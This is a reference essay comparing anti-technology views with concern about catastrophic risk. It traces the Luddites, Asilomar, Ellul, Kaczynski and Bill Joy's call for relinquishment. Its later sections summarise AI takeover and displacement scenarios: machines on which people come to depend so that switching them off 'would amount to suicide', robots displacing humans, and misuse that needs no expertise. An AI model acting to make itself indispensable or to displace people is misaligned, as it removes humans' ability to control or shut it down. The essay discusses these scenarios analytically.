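# Whether opposition to technology differs from concern about catastrophic technological risk

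## What the two positions claim, and who the Luddites were

Opposition to technology is the view that modern technology, or some large part of it, does more harm than good and that people should give it up. Concern about catastrophic technological risk is the view that a few particular technologies could cause a civilisation-scale disaster, at worst killing everyone. The technologies that have raised this concern include nuclear weapons, engineered organisms, microscopic self-replicating machines and, above all in recent years, superintelligence, which is artificial intelligence (AI) that far surpasses people at nearly all mental tasks. Critics often call both groups Luddites, after the English textile workers who broke machines in the 1810s. Some use the word simply as an insult. Others seriously argue that fear of extinction amounts to opposition to technology in practice, regardless of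 what the people who hold it think of other technologies.

The label "Luddite" matters because it can cut off discussion. In June 2026 NPR's *Get with the times* quoted David Friedberg, a technology investor and White House adviser, as saying that the prediction that AI will destroy jobs "is a Luddite idea that is being disproven every single day". Anyone can check against employment figures whether the prediction is being disproven, but calling it Luddite only describes the sort of person who would believe it. In a passage that appears in Monash Lens' *I'm a Luddite. You should be one, too* (2021), the consulting firm Accenture warned that too much caution about AI in health care would create "a luddite culture of following the herd". Brian Merchant, a technology journalist, recalled on 99% Invisible's *Blood in the Machine* that he and his colleagues were called Luddites especially when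 they reported something critical. If someone warns that a technology could kill everyone, calling the warning Luddite dismisses it without addressing whether it is true or how good the evidence for it is.

### Two kinds of belief

Under the standard definition, which comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, an existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. Lost potential covers outcomes that people survive but can never recover from, such as an irreversible collapse. A war that killed a hundred million people and left the rest able to rebuild would be a catastrophe but not an existential one.

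"Technological pessimism" can mean the judgment that technology has made life worse overall, or the forecast that a particular technology will turn out badly. Arguments on this subject tend to switch between the two meanings. Someone who expects superintelligence to end in disaster is a pessimist in the second sense, but need not regret antibiotics or the railway.

A negative judgment of technology as a whole and the fear of extinction are logically independent, so a person may hold both, either or neither. Somebody may think that cars and telephones have ruined social life and still expect humanity to last a million years. Somebody else may want more reactors, vaccines and rockets, but believe that a certain kind of virus research could kill everyone. Fearing extinction does not require thinking it likely. A person who gives a new technology a 95 per cent chance of making everyone richer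 and a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone thinks it will probably go well, but may still want a halt until the risk is lower.

Although the two positions are independent, people who disagree about the worth of modern life can still vote for the same ban. If the only way to prevent some disaster were to give up computing for good, the campaigners' beliefs would still differ, but the difference wouldn't matter to anyone with a computer. So a fair test has to consider what people ask for as well as what they believe.

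The test used here consists of five questions, which were devised for this reference and not taken from any author it discusses. What does the person oppose? On what ground do they oppose it? What remedy do they want? What would someone have to show or do for a halt to end (the exit condition)? What does the person say about other technologies? These questions would distinguish, for example, a campaigner for bridge safety from someone who wants no bridges at all.

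| Question | Campaigner for bridge safety | Opponent of bridges |
|---|---|---|
| Target | One suspension bridge with corroded cables | All bridges |
| Ground | It may fall and kill the people on it | Bridges bring traffic and spoil the valley |
| Remedy | Close it and replace the cables | Build no more, and pull down the rest |
| Exit condition | An engineer finds that the new cables hold | None |
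| Other technologies | Drives over other bridges; supported the tunnel | Fought the railway and the road as well |

These two might well attend the same protest against the same bridge. Real people's answers, however, do not always fit one position so clearly. Suppose the safety campaigner will accept nothing less than proof that the bridge can never fall. No engineer can supply that proof, so the bridge stays closed permanently, and a driver who wants to cross has some reason to say that the campaigner and the opponent of bridges want the same thing. Or suppose the campaigner has found a fatal flaw in each of the last nine bridges proposed. We would then begin to doubt that the cables are the campaigner's real reason for objecting.

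In March 1812, a Manchester writer signing himself "An Old Weaver" also used a bridge as an example. His handbill, reproduced in The National Archives' *Why did the Luddites protest?*, told of ferrymen who rioted against a new bridge over the Thames, although it spared thousands of travellers the toll and trouble of taking the boat. He argued that the men then rioting against machinery were just as unreasonable. The ferrymen in his story object to the bridge because it will take their living, not because they oppose bridges in general or expect this one to fall. The machine-breakers of 1812 were much closer to these ferrymen than to either person in the table.

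### The machine-breakers of 1811 to 1817

The Luddites were skilled textile workers in the English Midlands and North. Kevin Binfield (2004), who edited their letters and proclamations, dates their activity from March 1811 to April 1817 and places the worst of it in the first two years. They belonged to several trades, and each trade objected to a different machine.

The Luddites of Nottinghamshire, Derbyshire and Leicestershire were framework knitters, who made stockings on a hand-worked machine called the stocking frame. The frame was not new. Carl Griffin, in *Luddism, Machine-Breaking and the Swing Riots*, dates its arrival to around 1600. Most knitters rented their frames and took in work from merchants known as hosiers, who paid by the piece. According to Adrian Randall (2006), in *'Engines of Mischief'*, the dispute was largely over the wide frame. On a standard frame, a knitter made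 a whole stocking in one piece. On a wide frame, the knitter, increasingly a woman, made a flat sheet of cloth to be cut into stockings and sewn up at the back. These "cut-ups" were cheap, and the knitters thought them shoddy. They also took so little skill that hosiers could give the work to women and to "colts", workers who had not served the seven-year apprenticeship that the law required. Wide frames had long been used to make pantaloons without anyone objecting, and the trouble began when hosiers used them for stockings.

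In the West Riding of Yorkshire the leading trade was the croppers, who trimmed the nap from woollen cloth with hand shears weighing forty or fifty pounds. The gig mill raised the nap by machine and the shearing frame cut it, so together they threatened the whole craft. In Lancashire and Cheshire the main grievance was the steam-powered loom, which was used in large factories and lowered skilled weavers' pay. Hunger made matters worse, as the harvests of 1810 and 1811 were poor and the United States had closed its ports to British ships in 1809 in response to Britain's wartime restrictions on trade with France.

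Early in 1811, at the village of Arnold outside Nottingham, knitters broke into workshops and removed the jack-wires from the frames they objected to, which stopped the frames without damaging them. According to Griffin, they left the wires in local churches, to be returned once the hosiers paid fair prices and employed apprenticed men, but the hosiers refused. On 11 March a crowd of knitters gathered in Nottingham to complain, dispersed, and that night smashed frames at Arnold; Randall gives the number as fifty, Griffin as sixty. Two weeks later the hosiers met, condemned the attacks and recommended a return to the old prices, and the summer was quiet. In November, with trade worse and wide frames spreading, a party attacked the house of a hosier named Hollingworth at Bulwell. One attacker was shot and killed. The others got in, broke the furniture and every wide frame, and left the standard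 frames alone.

By the end of the year threatening letters were appearing under the name of Ned Ludd, an apprentice who had supposedly smashed his frame with a hammer in 1779 and who probably never existed. Workers elsewhere adopted the name. From February 1812 croppers around Huddersfield and Leeds broke shearing frames, first in small workshops and then in large mills. On the night of 12 April armed guards at Rawfolds Mill drove off an attack and killed two of the attackers. George Mellor and other Luddites then murdered the owner of a different mill, William Horsfall. In Lancashire and Cheshire machine-breaking happened alongside food riots. Spinners, carters and colliers who rioted over food at Macclesfield on 13 April went to a steam-powered factory at Edgley the next day and broke its looms.

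Parliament had already raised the maximum penalty for frame-breaking from fourteen years' transportation to death. The Frame Breaking Act of 20 March 1812 also required anyone who had another person's frame in the house and saw it broken to tell the owner within 24 hours and a magistrate within 48, or face prosecution. Lord Byron opposed the measure in the House of Lords, asking whether ministers would put up "a gibbet in every field" (quoted in Matthew Smith, *The Fourth Industrial Revolution and the Ghosts of Ned Ludd*). The government sent some 12,000 troops against the Luddites, more than Wellington took to the Iberian Peninsula in 1808. In January 1813 the authorities at York hanged seventeen men. Frame-breaking resumed in the Midlands in 1814 and 1816, but the movement never recovered its strength.

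### What the Luddites wanted

The framework knitters published their terms on 1 January 1812, in a declaration from "Ned Lud's Office, Sherwood Forest". The text, in Marxists Internet Archive's *England History. The Luddites and the Combination Acts*, deals more with prices than with philosophy. The knitters claimed a right under a charter of Charles II to destroy frames that made fraudulent goods. They listed the kinds of net and hose they considered spurious and the prices they expected, which had been set in 1809 and 1810. They would also break any frame whose workmen were not paid the agreed price in coin.

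Historians have used such documents to argue that the Luddites opposed a use of machines and not machines as such. In *The machine breakers*, the classic statement of this view, Eric Hobsbawm (1952) called much of the wrecking "collective bargaining by riot". His argument is partly practical. Knitters worked alone or in small groups across dozens of villages, had no strike fund and could not picket every cottage, but no strike-breaker could work a broken frame. Workers in dispute destroyed whatever would hurt the employer most, whether or not they objected to the thing itself. In 1802, for example, the shearmen of Wiltshire burned clothiers' barns and hay-ricks and cut down their trees.

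Hobsbawm grants that other machine-breakers, including the shearmen, did hate particular new machines, but he argues that even then workers judged a machine by what it would do to their employment and standing. Printers accepted power presses after 1815 with little trouble, and fought only when later typesetting machines threatened to downgrade them. Rioters in Lancashire in 1778 to 1780 spared spinning jennies of up to twenty-four spindles and destroyed the larger ones, which suited only factories. Merchant, who has written a history of the Luddites, similarly told NPR that they hated how employers used the machinery to cut prices, quality and wages. Binfield adds that Luddism died down when the government lifted its trade restrictions, food became cheaper and some employers made concessions, even though the machines were still there. But he also says that spies, soldiers and hangings had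 an effect in the same months, which weakens that argument.

The economic historian Robert Skidelsky took a different view, writing in Project Syndicate (2014) that the Luddites blamed their misfortune on the machines themselves, and some of the evidence supports him. In a Yorkshire letter printed by Randall, someone writing in Ned Ludd's name orders a Mr Smith to pull down "those detestable Shearing Frames" and offers him no price at which he might keep them. The writer of another letter told a Stockport manufacturer that his party would destroy dressing machines and steam looms whoever owned them. Near Nottingham, in January 1812, masked men broke five frames in George Ball's workshop, all of them "working at the full price" according to a reward poster held by The National Archives. Ball's workmen signed a statement on the poster that they had never had cause to complain, though they were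 testifying for their employer, and the owner of one of the frames had put £125 towards the reward. A magistrate who wrote to London the following month could find no motive for some of the attacks, but thought that resentment of the hosiers who underpaid had been "the leading feature" throughout.

The historians' case is therefore strongest for Nottinghamshire, where the movement began, and weaker further north. Randall, who makes the case himself, also calls resistance to labour-saving technology the one defining feature of Luddism. The croppers wanted one machine, the shearing frame, gone on any terms. But they earned their living with shears, and the knitters with a machine two centuries old, and neither trade proposed giving up these tools.

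A Nottinghamshire Luddite's answers to the five questions would show that he opposed certain frames in certain uses, on grounds of pay and quality. He worked a machine for a living, and he wanted those frames out of use until the hosiers kept to the agreed prices and methods. The original Luddites therefore held neither of the positions now called Luddite, since they did not reject technology and their objections had nothing to do with the end of the world.

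### The objection about force

Another criticism of the Luddites is that they imposed their preferences on other people. An essay for the American Institute for Economic Research (AIER), a free-market body, contrasts them with the Amish, who do without much of modern technology but leave everyone else free to use it. The essay argues that today's neo-Luddites would also impose their preferences, through regulation.

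He is plainly right about the Luddites. The men who broke George Ball's frames beat him first. Ned Ludd's proclamation of December 1811, transcribed in The National Archives' *The proclamation of Ned Ludd*, threatened death to informers and to any constable who made enquiries. The Old Weaver spoke up for customers in 1812, asking what right any man had to stop thousands from buying their goods cheap. Defenders of the Luddites reply that they had few other means, because trade unions were illegal, most workers had no vote, and Parliament had thrown out a minimum-wage bill for weavers in 1808. This explains the violence better than it excuses it, since the weavers of Royton, near Manchester, who were in much the same distress, published a refusal that same year to join in anything illegal.

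The Amish comparison also applies to present-day fears about technology. Someone who dislikes smartphones can stop using one, but abstaining does not protect someone who believes that an engineered virus or a superintelligence could kill everyone, because the disaster would reach abstainers too. Any effective remedy must therefore bind people who do not share the fear. In this respect, people who worry about extinction are less like the Amish than many who reject technology outright, and critics who object to compulsion are right that such remedies involve it. But supporting compulsion does not by itself make someone a Luddite. People who like cars and houses vote for speed limits and building codes, which also bind the unwilling.

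### How the name became an insult

*Luddite* (2025), on the etymology site Wordorigins, gives *The Times* of 30 January 1812 as its earliest example of the word. For more than a century afterwards, the word was rare and referred to the machine-breakers themselves. People held them in contempt long before "Luddite" came to mean anyone who opposes technology. Merchant traces this contempt to the prosecutors, who portrayed the Luddites as misguided vandals. Randall thinks the picture of them as blindly hostile to machines came largely from Victorian pride in industry.

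Writers began to apply the word to other people in the 1940s. The BBC's *Are you a Luddite?* (2012) gives 1970 as the *Oxford English Dictionary*'s first date for the general sense, but Wordorigins has found it in the *Houston Chronicle* of February 1947. There the columnist George Sokolsky asked for more regard for the social consequences of a new technology, but said he was not recommending "a Luddite attitude toward atomic energy". The oldest example found so far therefore comes from a writer who wanted caution about a technology that could kill on a vast scale, and who felt the need to reject the label.

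In *Intellectuals as natural Luddites*, part of a 1959 lecture, the novelist and scientist C. P. Snow gave literary intellectuals that name because he thought they had never tried to understand the industrial revolution, let alone accept it. By then "Luddite" described an attitude. Google's count of words in printed books shows its use rising 300-fold between 1960 and 2000. The count is full of errors but probably right about so large a change. The BBC found people applying the word to opponents of identity cards, of the supermarket chain Tesco and of goal-line technology in football. The historians Emma Griffin and Katrina Navickas both told the BBC that the modern usage is wrong. Binfield objects equally to the word's use as an insult and to its adoption by admirers. Admirers have nonetheless taken it up again with some enthusiasm in 2025 and 2026.

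The term "neo-Luddite" is newer. The psychologist Chellis Glendinning popularised it with a manifesto in 1990. Andrew Maynard, who studies the risks of new technologies, notes in The Conversation that people now apply it to two quite different groups. The first consists of entrepreneurs and experts who believe in technology's power to do good but want a more measured pace to prevent avoidable and perhaps catastrophic harm. His examples are Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and Bill Gates, who were all nominated for a mocking "Luddite Award" in 2015 after they voiced worries about AI. The second group rejects modern technologies as damaging to society. His example is New York's Luddite Club, whose young members favour flip phones, crafts and printed books.

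Maynard sorts people by their attitude to technology, not by the remedies they propose. Members of the Luddite Club reject the most technology, but they mostly change their own habits and ask little of anyone else. People who admire technology but fear a catastrophe need rules for everyone to get what they want.

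## Scientists who paused their own work and critics who rejected industrial society, 1945 to 1999

Both groups that Maynard describes have roots in the decades after the Second World War. Some physicists and biologists asked for limits on technologies they had helped create, while other writers concluded that industrial society as a whole was the problem. One of these writers, the mathematician and murderer Ted Kaczynski, argued that limits on single technologies can never last. If he was right, anyone who fears one technology must either accept it or give up nearly all technology, and the distinction between the two groups loses most of its practical meaning.

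### Physicists and the hydrogen bomb

Some scientists in the American atomic bomb project wanted international control of the weapon before its first test. The Franck Report of June 1945, quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *The Russell-Einstein Manifesto*, said that only a "lack of mutual trust" could block an agreement to prevent nuclear war.

The hydrogen bomb made the danger far larger. In July 1955, *The Russell-Einstein Manifesto* warned that radioactive dust from a war with many such bombs might end the human race. Nine others, most of them physicists, signed it with Russell and Einstein. Citing the best authorities, they described extinction as possible, not certain, and reported that the people who knew most were the gloomiest.

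The signatories asked governments to renounce war. They would have welcomed an agreement to give up nuclear weapons, but only as a first step, because they expected both sides to start making hydrogen bombs again as soon as a war broke out. Any plan to relinquish a dangerous technology faces this problem, because engineers will still know how to build it. The manifesto does not oppose science or industry in general, and it ends with the prospect of continual progress in knowledge and happiness. Yet the signatories meant the renunciation of war to be permanent. A permanent demand is therefore poor evidence of hostility to technology unless it covers a wide range of technologies.

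### The recombinant-DNA pause

Recombinant DNA is DNA made by joining pieces from different organisms. In 1971 the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. He postponed the experiment after colleagues objected. In 1973, biologists at a research conference asked the US National Academy of Sciences to look into the possible hazards of such work, and it set up a committee chaired by Berg.

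In July 1974 the committee published a letter asking scientists everywhere to hold off on two kinds of experiment. The first would give bacteria a resistance to antibiotics, or an ability to make toxins, that they did not naturally have. The second would join DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. The committee asked only for care in experiments with other animal DNA. The halt was voluntary and was to last until scientists better understood the hazards or could adequately keep the new molecules from spreading.

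About 140 people, most of them biologists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 to decide whether to end the pause. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, record that the participants agreed to resume most of the work under two principles. Researchers should build containment into the design of each experiment and match its strength to the estimated risk.

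The statement sets out four levels of physical containment. Minimal-risk work needed only laboratory coats and a ban on eating and smoking. Low-risk work added safety cabinets and a ban on pipetting by mouth. Moderate-risk work needed gloves, filters and lower air pressure than outside, so that air leaked in rather than out. High-risk work needed air locks, showers on leaving and treatment of all waste. The organisers put more trust in biological barriers, meaning bacteria and carrier molecules too weak to survive outside the laboratory. They expected these to make experiments safer by many orders of magnitude, although several were still under development when the meeting ended.

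They then assigned experiments to levels. Joining DNA from bacteria that swap genes in nature required only the minimal level. Work with DNA from warm-blooded animals required the moderate level and weakened bacteria, because the DNA might contain viruses that infect people. Three kinds of work remained off limits: cloning DNA from highly dangerous microbes, cloning toxin genes, and growing more than ten litres of any culture that could make a harmful product. The organisers wanted protection to be strictest at the start and to change as knowledge improved. The US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines on this model in 1976 and began to loosen them within a few years because no harm had appeared.

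Science for the People, a group of left-wing scientists, objected at the time that the conference let researchers regulate themselves, and Senator Edward Kennedy complained that they were making public policy in private. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, imposed its own moratorium on the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, came to regret signing it and called the dangers imaginary. Later critics say the organisers reduced a moral and political question to one of laboratory safety by keeping biological warfare and the genetic alteration of people off the agenda. The reference article *Asilomar Conference* still describes the wider lessons as controversial. The safety record has been clean, but that could be because the precautions worked or because they were never needed.

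Asilomar is good evidence that scientists can pause part of a field they value and resume it on stated terms. It is weaker evidence about extinction risk, because the organisers worried instead about disease and ecological disruption, which they could hope to learn about from small experiments. Someone who thinks the first serious mistake could cause extinction cannot plan to learn this way, and will find it much harder to say what would justify ending a pause.

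### Ellul and the neo-Luddites

The French sociologist Jacques Ellul gave the critics of industrial society their most influential theory. His main book on the subject appeared in French in 1954 and in English, as *The Technological Society*, in 1964. He used "technique" to mean every method that people have rationally worked out to get a result as efficiently as possible, including methods of management, advertising and government as well as machines.

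Ellul held that these methods form a system. According to the International Jacques Ellul Society's *Ellul and Technique*, a change to any element affects all the others. Ellul himself dismissed attempts to keep some elements and discard others as "completely invalid". That is a much stronger claim, because a part can affect the rest of a system and still be removable, as the appendix is from the body.

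The New Atlantis' *Confronting the Technological Society* notes that readers have long complained of fatalism in Ellul's *The Technological Society*. The sociologist Robert Merton, in his foreword to the English edition, defended the book against the charge of being a Luddite tract. Ellul corresponded with Kaczynski, but Mosaic's *The Unabomber, Technology, Nihilism, and a World without Moral Order* (2023) says Ellul never became an anti-technology radical. He evidently did not think his theory required anyone to destroy the technological system.

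Chellis Glendinning popularised the term "neo-Luddite" with *Notes toward a Neo-Luddite Manifesto* (1990, The Anarchist Library). Its first principle is that neo-Luddites "are not anti-technology", but it also calls for dismantling six technologies: nuclear, chemical, genetic-engineering, electromagnetic and computer technologies, and television. She favoured replacing them with community solar, wind and water power, organic farming and techniques for resolving conflict.

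Her disclaimer is sincere, but getting rid of chemical, electromagnetic and computer technologies would end most of modern industry, including the factories that make solar panels. She objected to television because it controls minds and disrupts community life, but to genetic engineering because it poses "unprecedented risks", and she closed by warning that the present way of living leads to the destruction of all life. Neo-Luddites can therefore fear catastrophe too, so a person's reason for objecting does not by itself show which group they belong to.

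Other neo-Luddites were less strict. Roszak, in *In Defense of the Living Earth*, admits to enjoying films, electricity and even good television, and thinks, unlike Kaczynski, that a neo-Luddite may make such compromises.

### Kaczynski's argument

Kaczynski taught mathematics at Berkeley before moving to a cabin in Montana. Between 1978 and 1995 he killed three people and wounded 23 with bombs, most of which he sent by post. He got his manifesto published in September 1995 by threatening to kill again, and his family recognised the style and went to the police. The technologists Ray Kurzweil and Bill Joy later quoted its passage on intelligent machines, and other attackers have since taken up the manifesto's cause.

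In outline, the argument of Kaczynski (1995), in *Industrial Society and Its Future*, runs as follows:

1. Modern technology is a single system whose parts depend on one another. Advanced medicine, for example, needs chemistry, physics, computing and a rich industrial economy, so people cannot remove the bad parts and keep the good.
2. The system necessarily takes away freedom, because it can run only if large organisations regulate what people do.
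3. No law or custom can hold back a single technology permanently. Laws change, while an innovation stays once people have come to depend on it.
4. Freedom and dignity matter more than long life or the avoidance of pain.
5. People should therefore get rid of the whole industrial system.

The car is his best example for the second and third premises. At first nobody had to own one, and drivers gained freedom without taking any from pedestrians. Then cities spread out until most people could no longer walk to work, and drivers became subject to licensing, insurance requirements and traffic laws. Each step looked like an improvement, but together they produced a way of life that nobody had chosen and that few people could leave.

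Kaczynski wanted revolutionaries to increase the stresses on industrial society and, when it broke down, to destroy the factories and burn the technical books. He admitted that a sudden breakdown would kill many people, because the world cannot feed its population without advanced technology. Anyone who fears a civilisation-scale disaster would have to count such a breakdown as one. If industry never recovered, the breakdown would also meet Bostrom's definition of an existential catastrophe, because humanity would have permanently lost most of its potential.

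In *The Unabomber's Ethics*, the philosopher Ole Martin Moen (2019) disputes the fourth premise, arguing that Kaczynski judges harms by a double standard. Kaczynski thinks a hunter threatened by disease can bear it stoically, but he doesn't think the same of an office worker who faces pollution or bureaucracy. Moen also says that Kaczynski considers only the harms of technology. This is slightly unfair, because the manifesto's first paragraph grants that industry has greatly lengthened lives in rich countries, though Kaczynski gives this almost no weight. Without the double standard, the case for destroying everything fails even if the other premises are true.

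But Moen's reply does not answer the challenge to selective limits. A person may value modern medicine and still be wrong to think that society can keep it while giving up, say, the engineering of viruses. Such a person's attitude differs from Kaczynski's, but if the first and third premises hold, they have no workable policy for acting on it.

### Technologies given up while the rest went on

The first premise is flawed because the parts of a system can all depend on a common foundation without each being necessary to the others. A society that gave up chemistry would also lose modern medicine, which depends on it. But a society can give up nerve gas and keep its chemists, because chemistry does not depend on nerve gas.

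The United States, at least, gave up biological weapons while keeping the beneficial uses of biology. President Nixon ended the American weapons programme in 1969, and the military destroyed its stocks over the next few years. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and came into force in March 1975, a month after Asilomar. It forbids member states to develop or keep germs and toxins of types or in quantities that have no peaceful justification. Most of the world's governments have joined. Vaccine-making, hospital microbiology and brewing carried on as before, and genetic engineering grew into an industry.

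Kaczynski himself describes a second case in *Anti-Tech Revolution*, which he wrote in prison and published in 2016. He calls the international phase-out of chlorofluorocarbons, the gases that damaged the ozone layer, a clear success. He says it succeeded because the gases had little economic importance and industry could find substitutes. This explanation is reasonable, but it contradicts his original claim that the parts of technology are inseparable, because it means society can discard a technology that is unimportant and replaceable. Ten pages earlier, he had written that nobody had limited the development of powerful but dangerous technologies at all.

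These cases do not refute his narrower claim that society will not give up a technology on which its economy or military power depends. Biological weapons were unreliable in battle, and the United States already had nuclear ones. No government that joined the Convention had to give up a major industry or its main means of defence. The cases also do not show that a ban will hold everywhere. The Soviet Union, one of the treaty's sponsors, secretly expanded its programme after signing and employed tens of thousands of people in it. In 1992, after the Soviet Union had broken up, Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted that the programme had existed. The treaty has no inspection system that might have detected it. No one gave up the underlying knowledge either, because the vats and skills that produce vaccines can also produce weapons.

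Kaczynski would add that fifty years is not permanent. Like Russell and Einstein, he argues that a banned technology remains available to whoever breaks the agreement. How much this matters depends on the danger. A ban that nine countries in ten obey will prevent most of the harm from a polluting gas, but it may prevent none of the harm from a technology that could kill everyone if a single country built it.

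### The ruin of complex life

In 1995 Kaczynski rested his case mainly on freedom and dignity. He later added a forecast of catastrophe, first in *Why the Technological System Will Destroy Itself* (2011) and then in his 2016 book. The forecast starts from competition among what he calls self-propagating systems, which include nations, corporations and political movements. He illustrates this with a forest divided among small rival kingdoms. Those that clear the most trees can feed the largest armies, so they conquer the kingdoms that hold back. Eventually the winners ruin the forest and collapse.

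When travel was slow, such a collapse stayed local. Fast transport and communication have produced a small number of competitors that operate worldwide, and the failure of one can bring down the rest. Kaczynski contrasts this with the evolution of the mammal's body, in which cells mostly cooperate because natural selection has tested millions of animals over millions of generations. Global powers number only a few dozen or a few hundred, and they will not get many trials. He concludes that if technological development runs its course, it will probably leave a "dead planet" on which only bacteria, algae and other simple organisms might survive.

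The argument about trials is serious, and people who welcome most technology make similar arguments about extinction. The rest of Kaczynski's case is much weaker. He concedes that he cannot prove his propositions and that his prediction of a dead planet is a personal opinion. As Moen points out, he also insists that no society can predict its own behaviour over any long period, which is hard to reconcile with his confidence about how this one must end. Moen adds that Nick Bostrom, who favours using technology to enhance people, shares the worry about competitive races but draws nearly opposite conclusions. Bostrom wants research on the risks and stronger international cooperation, because he thinks technology could also lead to a very good future.

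In his later writing, Kaczynski therefore rejects technology outright and also fears the end of complex life, but his answers to the five questions still look nothing like those of the scientists at Asilomar.

| Question | The Asilomar scientists | Kaczynski |
|---|---|---|
| Target | A few kinds of gene-splicing experiment | All technology that depends on large-scale organisation |
| Ground | New organisms might cause disease or upset ecosystems | Loss of freedom and dignity, and later the ruin of complex life |
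| Remedy | A pause, then containment matched to the risk | The destruction of industrial society |
| Exit condition | Better knowledge of the hazards, or adequate containment | None |
| Other technologies | Worked in molecular biology and expected great benefits from it | Would keep only what a small community can make unaided, such as water wheels |

### Jonas and Drexler

Hans Jonas, a German-born philosopher who taught in New York, is harder to place in either group. In *The Imperative of Responsibility*, published in German in 1979 and in English in 1984, he argued that when a technology might put all of humanity at stake, people should give the bad forecast more weight than the good one, even if the bad one is less likely. He held that people may gamble with their own property or lives, but have no right to gamble with everyone's existence. He also contrasted technology with evolution,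 which takes small steps and can survive its errors. Engineers take large steps quickly and may get no chance to correct their mistakes.

Jonas did not want to abolish industry, and his rule applies only to the largest stakes. But he meant it to protect human nature as well as human survival, and he worried about genetic alteration and the control of behaviour, as Kaczynski later did. The rule is also easy to apply too broadly. An imaginative critic can describe how almost any powerful invention might lead to disaster, and if every such forecast takes priority over every hopeful one, very few will be allowed. It is also unclear how to apply the rule when stopping is forecast to be disastrous too, for example because people will starve without a new technology.

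K. Eric Drexler, an American engineer, strongly supported the technology he warned about. His *Engines of Creation* (1986) predicted "assemblers", molecular machines that would build objects atom by atom and could cure disease and make goods cheaply. Some would be replicators, able to copy themselves. Drexler imagined a replicator that takes 1,000 seconds to make a copy. After ten hours, or 36 doublings, there would be about 69 billion of them. In less than two days they would outweigh the Earth if they did not run out of raw material first. He warned that tough replicators let loose in nature could outcompete real bacteria and reduce the living world to dust within days, a disaster he called grey goo.

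Drexler nevertheless argued against trying to stop the development of assemblers. Researchers in chemistry, biology and computing were all moving towards them, so a ban would have to reach into many useful fields. A country that halted alone would hand the lead to its rivals, and a worldwide ban would be very hard to verify. He proposed that democracies cooperate to develop assemblers first, keep early replicators in sealed laboratories, and build defences before dangerous versions could spread. Kaczynski also doubted that anyone could hold back a single technology, and he too considered the danger from rivals. He accepted the risk that dictators might come to control the industrial system, and suggested that this might even be preferable, because dictators' economies were inefficient and more likely to break down.

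## Bill Joy's call to give up three technologies, 2000

Drexler's warning about self-copying machines led one of his admirers, the computer engineer Bill Joy, to the opposite conclusion. Joy had written much of the Berkeley version of the Unix operating system, co-founded Sun Microsystems and helped create the Java programming language. In April 2000 he published a long essay, *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000), in *Wired*, a magazine that had promoted digital technology for most of the previous decade. He argued that genetics, nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of atoms and molecules) and robotics (by which he meant intelligent machines generally) could make people extinct, and that the only realistic response was to give up some of this work.

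Joy's proposal was broader than the biologists' pause on a few kinds of experiment in the 1970s, but narrower than Kaczynski's aim of abolishing nearly all modern technology. Much of the argument that followed was about which of the two it was closer to.

### From self-copying machines to relinquishment

Joy's unease began in the autumn of 1998, when he met the inventor Ray Kurzweil in a hotel bar. Kurzweil expected people to merge with intelligent machines and gave him part of a forthcoming book on the subject. It included a passage by Kaczynski, though Joy learned who had written it only when he turned the page. Kaczynski supposes that machines can do everything better than people. If people then let the machines make the decisions, he argues, they may come to depend on them so heavily that turning them off "would amount to suicide". If people stay in charge, a tiny elite will have control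 and will no longer need anyone else's work. The elite might exterminate everybody else, get them to have fewer children until they died out, or look after them like domestic animals.

Joy found a similar forecast in the work of Hans Moravec, a leading robotics researcher. Moravec compared people facing superior robots to the marsupials of South America, nearly all of which died out within a few thousand years once mammals from North America could reach them by land. Joy took his worries to Danny Hillis, a supercomputer designer, but was not reassured when Hillis told him that the changes would come gradually and that people would get used to them.

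Joy's own argument starts from the fact that a bomb explodes only once, but a microbe, nanomachine or robot that can reproduce may go on multiplying after its makers lose control of it. He had worked for years on computer networks, where programs can also copy themselves out of control, but the worst they can do is disable a machine or network. In the physical world, he feared, uncontrolled copying could lead to a man-made plague, the grey goo that Drexler had described, or a species of robot that displaced people.

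He also thought that far more people would be able to cause such a disaster. Nuclear weapons required rare materials and closely guarded information, and biological and chemical weapons programmes tended to be large. He predicted that the new technologies would need neither rare materials nor large facilities, so an individual or a small group could cause destruction on that scale with knowledge alone. Joy called this "knowledge-enabled mass destruction". In 2000 he conceded to Walker, in *An Interview with Bill Joy*, that genetic engineers still had to do laboratory experiments, but he expected this barrier to fall as more of their work moved onto computers. He added that he worried less about a James Bond villain than about an ordinary business whose product had an unforeseen, disastrous effect.

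Joy did not explain in detail why wider access would make a deliberate attack so much more likely. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, quoted Joy's warning and gave a reason in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026). He argues that someone able to release a plague today probably has a doctorate, a promising career and a lot to lose, while most people who want to kill at random lack the skill. A technology that supplied the skill would remove this protection. Kaczynski was a rare person with both the motive and a doctorate, and Joy remarked that the world was lucky he was a mathematician and not a molecular biologist.

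Joy relied on other people's estimates of the size of the danger. The philosopher John Leslie put the risk of human extinction at 30 per cent or more. Kurzweil gave humanity "a better than even chance of making it through", and admitted that people had always accused him of optimism. Both figures are personal judgements. Joy gives no period for either, and neither man separated the three technologies from other dangers. Even so, the figures are very high compared with risks that have worried scientists before. Joy recalls that in 1945 physicists feared the first atomic test might set fire to the atmosphere, but went ahead after calculating the chance at three in a million, which is one hundred-thousandth of Leslie's 30 per cent.

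Joy considered two ways of living with the danger and rejected both. The first was for people to spread through the galaxy so that no single disaster killed everyone, but most would have to stay behind, and those who left would probably take the problem with them. The second was to build defences. Drexler had proposed a shield of protective nanomachines that would work like an immune system for the living world. Joy objected that immune systems sometimes attack the body, and that nothing could prevent such a shield from attacking the living world. He expected defences against engineered organisms and robots to come too late, or to be at least as dangerous as the threats. That left relinquishment, which he defined as choosing "to limit development of the technologies that are too dangerous" by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge.

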